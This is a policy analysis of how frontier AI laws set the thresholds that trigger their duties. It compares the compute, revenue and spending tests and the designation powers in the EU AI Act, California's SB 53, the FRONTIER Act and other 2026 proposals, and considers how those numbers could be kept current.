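Changing the rule from "both" to "either" brings in seven more developers, two risky and five harmless. Whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on the upper tier's duties. A legislature could reasonably accept the change if the tier requires a report that costs $200,000 to write, because the five harmless developers would spend $1 million in total, or $500,000 for each additional risky developer the law covers. It could reasonably reject the change if the tier requires government approval that delays a release and costs each company $200 million, because the harmless developers would then lose $1 billion, or $500 million for each additional risky developer.

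Legislators usually consider strict duties because the harm would be severe, so missing a risky developer is as much a concern as burdening a harmless one. This weakens the apparent case for pairing strict duties with strict triggers. Requiring developers to meet both tests before the duties apply is a poor solution, because it spares more harmless developers but also exempts some risky ones. Individual review takes more effort but can reduce both kinds of error.

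A lower tier also limits the damage when a developer that belongs in the upper tier falls outside it. A frontier developer with too little revenue for SB 53's upper tier still has some duties, whereas one that failed the revenue test in the June 2026 federal discussion draft would have had none.

### Who has to act when the answer is unclear

Individual review and a rebuttable presumption both end with a decision about a particular case, but under a presumption the duties apply before that decision. Suppose the regulator has enough staff to examine only eight of the 12 flagged developers this year. If the duties begin after a review, the other four have no upper-tier duties until next year, and some of them may be risky. There was a similar wait of ten months for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. If the law presumes that all 12 belong in the upper tier, they all have the duties from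 the start, and the harmless ones must show that they don't belong there.

A presumption also puts the burden of proof on the party that holds most of the evidence. The developer has the training records and test results, which an official would otherwise have to request. But the developer can submit only its most favourable results, so the regulator should require all the relevant ones. The process also favours companies with large legal departments. A harmless startup might accept the upper tier because complying for a year costs less than challenging the presumption.

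Letting developers rebut the presumption corrects only over-inclusion, because a developer that the presumption wrongly leaves out has no reason to draw attention to itself. Officials need a separate power to add the cases it leaves out.

### The EU AI Act's presumption and designation

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, mostly about documentation, copyright and training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, including with tests that simulate attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

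A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore capability, and compute serves as evidence. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if more than 10^25 FLOP were used to train it. The provider must notify the Commission and can argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds that the arguments are not sufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier.

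Suppose a company trains a model inefficiently, using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model scores no better than others trained with a fifth as much compute. OpenAI used nearly 80 times as much compute as the company did to train GPT-6 Astra. The company has a reasonable case, but it could not rely on that ratio alone, because Anthropic released frontier models in 2026 that had used less than 10^26 FLOP. It would need test results showing that its own model was well behind the frontier.

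The word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission should rarely accept such arguments. But the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. If the threshold stays where it is, more and more models above it will be ordinary, and the EU's procedure for exceptions could become routine.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria to consider.

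| Kind of basis | Criteria in Annex XIII |
|---|---|
| Resources used | The quality or size of the training data; the amount of training compute, which cost, training time or energy use can help indicate |
| The model and its test results | The number of parameters; the types of input and output; benchmarks and evaluations, including how adaptable and autonomous the model is and which tools it can use |
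| Use and impact | Its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access; the number of registered end-users |

None of the seven criteria concerns the developer's size or wealth. The annex does not weight the criteria, and it sets a threshold only for the number of business users. A customer-service model with 15,000 business users would meet that threshold, which covers only reach, but would not automatically enter the upper tier. The Commission would still have to consider whether the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

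Companies will find it hard to predict which models the Commission will designate. That would be a serious fault in the main trigger, but it is tolerable in a power for unusual cases. The power is useful for models such as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which was just below the compute threshold but scored like a model above it. A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

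On paper, this design handles errors better than any of the US designs, because rebuttal can release harmless models and designation can add dangerous ones. Both depend on officials doing the work, however, and officials may neglect powers they are not required to use. The US financial council's designation committee, for example, did not meet for five years.

### California, New York and Illinois

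SB 53 is simpler. Compute determines whether the law covers a developer, and revenue determines how much the developer has to do. The lower-revenue tier is weaker than a list of its duties suggests. Both large and small frontier developers must publish a transparency report, but only the large ones must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and only they face the statute's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

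In SB 53, the compute test is meant to identify risky companies, while the revenue test measures whether a company can afford the paperwork. In the case of the 20 developers, by contrast, tests A and B were both meant to identify risky companies. A dangerous developer with $400 million in revenue falls outside SB 53's upper tier because the legislature decided that a company of that size should have lighter duties, and a more accurate revenue figure would not change the result.

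That decision is easy to defend for duties such as sending regular summaries to the state, but harder to defend for security. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and a smaller company's weights may be just as useful to a thief.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered models that had both used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. To address the distillation loophole, it also covered any model distilled from one of those if the distillation cost over $5 million.

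The three state laws now share their scope, definitions and core duties, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. California's definition has no separate route for distilled models, so the laws became more consistent but lost some coverage. They differ more in their specific requirements. The RAISE Act sets up an oversight office and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits.

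The shared definitions leave little room for judgement about particular models. A developer whose model used more than 10^26 FLOP cannot escape them by showing that the model is harmless, and officials cannot apply them to a dangerous model that used less. But a developer can work out its status from two figures it already has or can calculate, without waiting for a decision.

### The three tiers of the July 2026 FRONTIER Act

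The June discussion draft that preceded the federal FRONTIER Act had much the same structure. It defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a news story on ArcaMax. The July bill lowered the revenue figure to $50 million over 36 months, added the $1 billion spending test and created a third tier. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

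Compute alone puts a developer in the lowest tier. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Most kinds of incident on the bill's list, such as theft of the weights or loss of control over the model, count even if nobody is hurt.

A substantial modification is a significant change in how the developer deploys the model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples in the U.S. House of Representatives text include releasing the weights and adding a feature. The duty to report therefore depends on an event as well as on the developer's status. This combination is sensible because releasing the weights can change the danger greatly without changing the compute or the developer.

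Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. They must register with the government, undergo an independent audit every year, and report catastrophic risks from their models, including those used internally. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department would license and oversee.

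The auditor would check whether the company does what its framework promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The verifier would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. The bill defines "good enough" as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the verifier a great deal of discretion. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* prefers this approach to writing fixed technical standards into the law.

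The verifier is the only outsider with a continuing right to see unredacted material, and size alone determines who has to hire one. A developer that spent $12 billion over three years but earned only $4 billion would not have to. Starting with the largest companies makes some practical sense, because few organisations can act as verifiers and the largest developers probably have many of the most capable models.

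Some of the bill's strongest powers apply to every tier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

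This is individual review, with the burden of proof on the government. It suits such a drastic measure, but it depends on someone noticing the danger. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers have no verifier, so the warning would have to come from their own incident reports or another source.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that outsiders might not know which companies are in the lowest tier, because the public registry starts with large developers. The bill therefore risks the same "null compliance" as New York's earlier AI rule. Requiring every frontier developer to register would cost very little and would largely solve the problem.

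Compute also limits the emergency power, because the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary could not use this power to stop a more efficient model that posed the same danger but was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. The EU can designate models below its compute threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act's review is limited to what the Act's initial test already covers.

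### The bills of late 2026

Three newer proposals rely more on examining companies and models individually. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

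The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of them and sets no binding federal safety standards. It would add a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan's original partner, the Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December, would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as in the FRONTIER Act.

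The SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or to keep a certain level of human oversight. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

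Under the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, tests of individual models would mostly determine which ones can be sold. This makes the initial trigger less important in one way, because a harmless model above it can still pass its evaluation and go on sale. But the trigger matters more than in SB 53 in another way, because every developer above it has to wait for the result, and a small company may lose its lead during the delay. A model below the trigger gets no evaluation at all, however strict the standard.

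*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement of the SAFE AI Act from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, refers to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" without giving a threshold for either. Because the bill's duties are so heavy, the threshold deserves as much debate as the powers. A low threshold could leave dozens of developers waiting for a small number of evaluators, while a high one might exclude the efficient models that have recently reached the frontier from evaluation.

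Using compute only as a first filter could reduce the problem. If 30 models crossed a low threshold in a year and eight had worrying or incomplete results on a short set of standard tests, evaluators could examine those eight fully and let the other 22 go on sale after a brief check. They should also examine a few of the 22, chosen at random, to find out how often the brief check misses something.

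### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs whose triggers and duties are known in most detail.

| Law or bill | How it joins the tests | Lower-tier duties | Upper-tier duties | How officials can correct individual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute creates a presumption about capabilities; the Commission can also designate a model using seven criteria | Documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In both directions, through rebuttal and designation |
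| California's SB 53 | Compute for the lower tier; compute and revenue for the upper tier | Transparency reports, incident reports | Published risk framework, fuller transparency reports, regular summaries of risks from internal use | None by individual designation or rebuttal |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Definitions shared with California | Similar core duties | Similar core duties; New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits | None within the shared definitions |
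| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Compute for the lowest tier; compute, revenue and spending for the two above it | Transparency reports, incident reports | Large: framework, annual audit, registration. Very large: continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Emergency orders for dangerous models, but only above the compute threshold |

More tests can make a law more accurate, but each one also adds a calculation for companies and a possible legal dispute. Under SB 53, a frontier developer needs one revenue figure a year to find its tier. Under the July bill, it would need new totals for both revenue and AI spending every month. A company far above the thresholds can do this in a few minutes, but one near them may need accountants. The companies near the thresholds are mostly the smaller ones that the tiers are supposed to spare.

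The gain in accuracy may also be small while there are few frontier developers. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* said of the June draft that "basically everyone is either a 'large' or nothing". If no company falls between two thresholds, the middle tier adds complexity without changing anyone's duties, although it might become useful later. A drafter can check this by listing the existing developers and counting how many would change tier without each test. A test that moves no companies, or moves only those the drafter wanted to keep in the upper tier, should probably be dropped.

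By this standard, the EU's designation power is worth including because it can add models that a compute threshold misses. The July bill's spending test is also worth including because it separates developers with large AI programmes from those that have trained one big model. The bill's revenue test is not, because it exempts only developers that spend heavily.

### One developer under several laws

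Different triggers can put the same company in several tiers at once. Imagine a developer with no affiliates that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It earns $100 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years. The EU presumes that its model poses systemic risk. California puts the company in the lower tier because of its revenue. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it would be a large developer and would need to publish a framework and be audited annually.

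A second company earns $2 billion a year, and its largest model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk as well, but the company would have no frontier duties under SB 53 or the July bill. Anthropic's proposal to use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers would cover this company, but not a startup that had trained an identical model. Making the compute threshold depend on the developer's size is a reasonable way to catch efficient models without burdening many small companies, but it would still miss a startup whose efficient model was dangerous.

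CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. A developer can therefore write one framework that meets the strictest version and reuse much of that work across jurisdictions, even where the laws differ in coverage. Incident reports are harder to reuse because a team that plans for California's deadline will miss New York's.

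Shared definitions save companies from working out their status under each law, but states that copy a definition also copy its mistakes. For example, a capable model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP falls below the compute threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Differences between jurisdictions can fill such gaps. For a developer that sells worldwide, the EU and US laws together work somewhat like an "either" rule, because a model below the American threshold may still need a risk assessment for Europe. Californians may benefit from the resulting safeguards, although California officials have no right to the European paperwork.

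This affects the argument over whether federal law should override state law. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. A single national trigger would have simplified compliance, but if it had missed some developers, fewer other laws would have covered them. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three late-2026 proposals would override stronger state laws. California has already proposed new measures, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories.

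Leaving room for stronger state laws is safer while legislators are still unsure where to set the thresholds. Congress could reduce the extra cost by standardizing the method for counting compute and spending and the format of incident reports, while letting states choose their own thresholds and duties. A developer would then calculate each figure once and compare it with each state's threshold.

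## Setting the numbers and keeping them up to date

A legislature that has chosen its tests still has to set the numbers in them. The best-known number in AI law, 10^26 FLOP, dates from the US executive order of 2023. No model on the market had crossed that threshold at the time, and Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that the order set it there because the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so a model above 10^26 would be a significant step into unfamiliar territory. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass the threshold, in February 2025.

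A threshold above every existing model makes sense in a law for studying the next generation of models, but much less in one about dangers that current models already pose. The drafter should therefore first decide whom the tier ought to cover today.

### How to choose a value

Suppose nine developers' largest training runs used 90, 60, 40, 30, 8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4 units of compute, where one unit is 10^25 FLOP. Tests suggest that the first five models could seriously help an attacker and the other four could not. The legislature wants to cover those five.

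The list has a wide gap between 8 and 1.5, and any threshold inside the gap covers the right developers. With a threshold of 1.6, though, the developer at 1.5 could be covered by mistake if it overestimated its compute by 10%. A threshold of 3.5 differs from both figures by a factor of about 2.3, which leaves enough room for the 30% errors that the European Commission accepts. Round numbers would do worse, since the EU's threshold (one unit) would cover seven of the nine developers and the American one (ten units) would miss the fifth.

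Real lists may have no convenient gap in which to place a threshold. For example, a cluster of models sits just above the EU threshold. A drafter then has to decide whether it is worse to set the number too high or too low, and choose accordingly.

The drafter must then consider how long the threshold will remain suitable. Suppose that next year all nine developers use four times as much compute, and that better training methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third of today's level. If the tier is meant to cover models with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known weapon, the threshold should fall from 3.5 units to about 1.2. It would then cover all nine developers, because the ability would have spread to most or all of them. If the tier is meant for studying the most advanced models, the threshold should rise to about 14 units, which would still cover only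 the original five developers.

The same technical progress therefore lowers the threshold needed for one purpose and raises it for the other, and after one year one value is twelve times the other. A law that serves both purposes probably needs two thresholds. Much of the disagreement about whether thresholds are too high or too low arises because people have different purposes in mind.

The drafter should also allow for the time it takes to change a number. If an amendment is likely to take two years and missing a dangerous model is the worse error, the number should suit the conditions expected in the second year, even if that means some unnecessary paperwork in the first.

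### Fixed numbers, indexes and relative definitions

A fixed number gives companies the most certainty. Unless it is unclear how to count, a developer can compare its planned training run with the number in the statute and know which tier it falls in. But the number does not adjust as the technology changes.

An indexed number changes by a formula, as US tax brackets do with consumer prices. This works well for revenue. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, includes a revenue threshold of $500 million, adjusted for inflation. But consumer prices are a bad index for the cost of training, because computing usually gets cheaper while most other things get more expensive. If a $100 million threshold rose to $103 million while the price of computing halved, a developer could use 2.06 times as many operations without crossing it.

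For compute, a legislature could use an index based on the largest training run so far, like the moving threshold that Kumar and Manning tested. The index would need a reliable published series, and developers keep many of the figures secret. A regulator could collect them in confidence and announce one number each year. But a single company could then change the status of others. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, and one laboratory trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would leave the tier, although it would be just as dangerous as before.

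The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this definition contains no number, it never needs an amendment to keep up. But it gives companies little certainty, because a developer has to know how its model compares with its rivals' models, and the answer can change whenever a rival releases a new one. The Act partly solves this by adding the compute presumption, so a developer above 10^25 FLOP knows that it has to notify the Commission, although one below can be less sure of its position.

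California's SB 1047 took another approach. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. *Legal Considerations* explains that this performance test was meant to cover later, more efficient models. Because the comparison was always with 2024, a model would stay covered even after others outperformed it. The final version dropped the performance test, which would have widened the law's coverage, and added the $100 million cost test, which narrowed it.

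| Kind of threshold | Example | What a developer can know before training | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | SB 53: 10^26 FLOP | Its status, if it can estimate its compute | Training methods improve and the number stays put |
| Indexed number | A tenth of the largest training run so far | Its status for the coming year, if the regulator announces the number in advance | One very large run releases other developers' models |
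| Comparison with the current best models | EU AI Act: high-impact capabilities | Little, without the added compute presumption | Dangerous models leave the tier when better ones appear |
| Comparison with the models of a fixed year | SB 1047 in May 2024: performance equal to a 10^26 model of 2024 | A rough forecast of its status | The old benchmarks become too easy to separate models |

The last approach suits fixed dangers best, but it needs an official who can convert it into a compute figure each year. Otherwise, every developer has to guess what a 2024 model would have scored.

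### Who can change the number

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power. Maldonado, writing after the June draft of the US federal bill came out, still gave the EU threshold as 10^25.

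Only California's legislature can change the numbers in SB 53. The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but these have no legal effect. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. If the department concludes this month that 10^26 FLOP misses important models, those models will probably stay outside the upper tier for at least another year.

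SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold from 2027, while the cost threshold stayed in the statute. If the agency did nothing, the original compute threshold of 10^26 operations would have remained in force. This was a sensible precaution, because a delay at the agency could otherwise have left the law with no compute threshold.

The July 2026 FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The summary from Lori Trahan's office mentions no power to lower them.

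| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Either |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after annual recommendations from a department | Either |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027 | Either |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | An official in the Commerce Department | Up only |

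Even with clear authority, US agencies move slowly. They normally have to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and then wait at least 30 days before the new rule takes effect. According to *Legal Considerations*, going from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress could also shorten the process in the statute or set a deadline.

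Changing the number may not be enough, so Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to be ready to replace the measure itself. In the 1990s, for example, US export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the Clinton administration had to revise the number repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An official who could adjust only a training compute threshold would face the same problem if most of a model's ability came from computing done while it answered.

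### Why increases alone cannot correct the threshold

The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover four of the five dangerous developers in the invented list. It would miss the fifth, which used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and could be covered only by lowering the threshold. Raising the threshold to 2 × 10^26 would change nothing, and raising it to 5 × 10^26 would exempt two more of the dangerous developers.

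The same is true of the revenue and spending thresholds. The upper tiers require a developer to exceed every threshold, so raising any one can only remove developers from those tiers. Lori Trahan's office describes the increases as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk". The increases can serve that aim only by removing developers that present less catastrophic risk.

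The restriction has decent reasons behind it. It stops an official from extending the agency's own authority to hundreds of companies, and it lets a startup below the threshold plan without worrying that a new rule will cover it. The power also deals with the problem of large training runs becoming routine. But it works better for a tier that follows the frontier than for one based on a fixed danger, and the bill defines catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of death, injury and damage.

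Congress could keep most of the protection by setting a range within which the official could move the compute threshold, such as 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. To lower the threshold, the official would have to publish evidence for the change and give companies a year's notice. A power to designate individual models, like the Commission's, would cover urgent cases in the meantime.

If the official can only raise a threshold, mistakes are also hard to reverse. Suppose the official raised the spending threshold from $1 billion to $5 billion, and a developer that had spent $4 billion then lost control of a model. Agencies can normally repeal their own rules, but the developer could argue that restoring the old threshold was a reduction that Congress had not authorised.

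### When an agency tried to change the Clean Air Act's numbers

US air pollution law shows what can happen when an agency has no power to change a threshold. The Clean Air Act's permit thresholds of 100 and 250 tons a year worked for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, because most sources that emit that much are large industrial plants. But an office building or a large school can emit hundreds of tons of carbon dioxide just by heating its rooms.

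When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to regulate greenhouse gases, it concluded that they counted towards these thresholds. It estimated that applications for one kind of construction permit would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. The number of facilities needing an operating permit would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million, and the yearly cost of running that programme would rise from $62 million to $21 billion. The agency therefore wrote a rule that raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons in most cases.

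In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected this solution. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that an agency cannot rewrite clear numbers in a statute because they produce bad results. The Court took the absurd results as a sign that the EPA had misread the Act and that greenhouse gases alone should not trigger these permits. The ruling had a fairly small practical effect, because the EPA could still require controls on greenhouse gases at facilities that needed a permit anyway for other pollutants. Those facilities produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with the 86% that the agency's own approach would have covered.

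The FRONTIER Act's power to increase thresholds would prevent a repeat of this problem. If the threshold of 10^26 FLOP came to cover hundreds of harmless models, the Under Secretary could raise it without asking Congress. But lowering it to 10^25 would contradict a clear number in the statute, and a court would probably strike down the change for the same reason the EPA lost.

Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small" motor as one of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court upheld the definition in 2011 because the statute was ambiguous. The department would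 find the same definition harder to defend today, because the statute never expressly asked it to define the term.

A drafter who wants an agency to update a definition should therefore write that power into the law, along with the measures the agency may use. An agency allowed to change a compute threshold might not be allowed to replace compute with another measure. If the permission is very broad, courts may refuse to let Congress hand over a decision of great economic importance without clear guidance.

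### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion threshold

Congress can also change a number itself and get it wrong. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter federal standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, after years of complaints that this burdened ordinary regional banks, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion, but in 2019 the Fed chose fairly light standards for most of them.

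Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $210 billion in assets. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and the bank expected them to take out another $100 billion the next.

That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review. The first of its four main findings was that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage basic risks. The next two were that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had not forced it to fix those they did find. The last was that the Federal Reserve's response to the 2018 law, together with a change in its supervisory policy, had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

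Under the earlier standards, the bank would have needed enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which would have given supervisors an early warning and a clear breach to act on. But the rule assumed a month of withdrawals, and the bank collapsed in two days. Barr concluded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, although they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

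So the higher threshold contributed to the failure but was not its main cause. The case is better evidence that a threshold based on size can miss other risks. Around 94% of the bank's deposits were above the limit for government insurance, which gave customers a strong reason to rush to withdraw their money, and total assets don't measure that risk. Growth also mattered, because the bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, but it would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024, about three years after it passed $100 billion. AI developers can grow faster than that, so a law that raises its thresholds should keep its waiting periods short.

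### The dispute over the compute threshold in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, lawmakers and companies began to argue about the compute threshold for frontier models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold in California and in the FRONTIER Act.

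David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post, in which he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones.

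Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer only if, besides meeting a compute threshold, it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, describing the draft bill as a translation of the framework into legislative language. If the bill keeps both the revenue and spending tests, a startup with $80 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt however much compute it used.

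Sacks's prediction is more plausible over a longer period. As more companies train models above 10^25 FLOP, the compute test will exclude fewer of them, and coverage will depend mostly on the size tests. A successful software company could pass $500 million in AI revenue while remaining far from the frontier. The framework also leaves open whether a company that retrains a downloaded model must count the compute used in the original training. If it must, a maker of coding tools with $600 million in revenue could be covered after slightly modifying Llama 3.1 405B.

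His comparison with the leading models is less convincing, because it is based on the largest training runs. The efficient Claude models that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described, some of which advanced the frontier, used less than ten times the proposed threshold.

In August, before the draft leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the broader charge that the company wants rules that hurt smaller rivals. He said it tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier developers (Fortune, 2026). Cimino's statement in October addressed four main criticisms of the draft, none of which concerned the compute threshold. He was mostly answering safety advocates, who thought the bill too weak.

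One complaint about Anthropic's draft bill was that it could not adapt. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would also override many state AI safety laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. Its June framework was more flexible about coverage. It called for an agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year, and suggested adding a capability threshold if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

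A regular review would also answer Sacks better than defending 10^25 as a permanent threshold. If the agency could move the threshold within limits set by Congress, it could raise the number once harmless companies began to cross it, or lower it if efficient models became dangerous with less compute.

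## Applying the rules to the AI developers of 2026

Bommasani recommended testing every proposed set of tiers on existing companies, because he found the debate about whom a tier would cover "often handwavy". According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, so companies now need to know whether they count as frontier developers.

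The tables below apply five rules to twelve developers. Two of the rules use training compute alone, with thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP. The others are the upper tier of California's SB 53, the top two tiers of the July 2026 FRONTIER Act, and the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, applied only to AI products.

### The figures for each developer

The most reliable financial figures are from Anthropic, which is about to sell shares to the public. It earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). US law penalises false statements in a prospectus, and Anthropic has kept revising its own, most recently in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. Its figure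 of $10 billion for the same quarter comes from an unnamed person, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Few developers report what they spend on AI, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five of them were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Most of the training compute estimates come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which stops in mid-2025, so some are for models that their developers have since replaced.

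The capability scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and date from late October 2026. The programmer Simon Willison quoted most of them on his blog. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) adds that the models from Meta and DeepSeek ranked below Moonshot's.

Safe Superintelligence represents well-funded laboratories without revenue, and Cursor, which makes a programming tool, represents firms that adapt other companies' models. Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2, according to Fortune (2026). In the table, "not found" does not mean that a company keeps the figure secret.

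| Developer | Revenue | AI spending, or chips in use at the end of 2025 | Largest training run with an estimate, in FLOP | Capability score, October 2026 | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion, Q3 2026 (press) | About $50 billion on compute planned for 2026; 1.74 million chips (research estimates) | 9.4 × 10^26, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 (research estimate) | 53, GPT-6 Astra | About 1 billion worldwide, September 2026 (research estimate); 185.6 million in the EU for search, September 2026 (company) |
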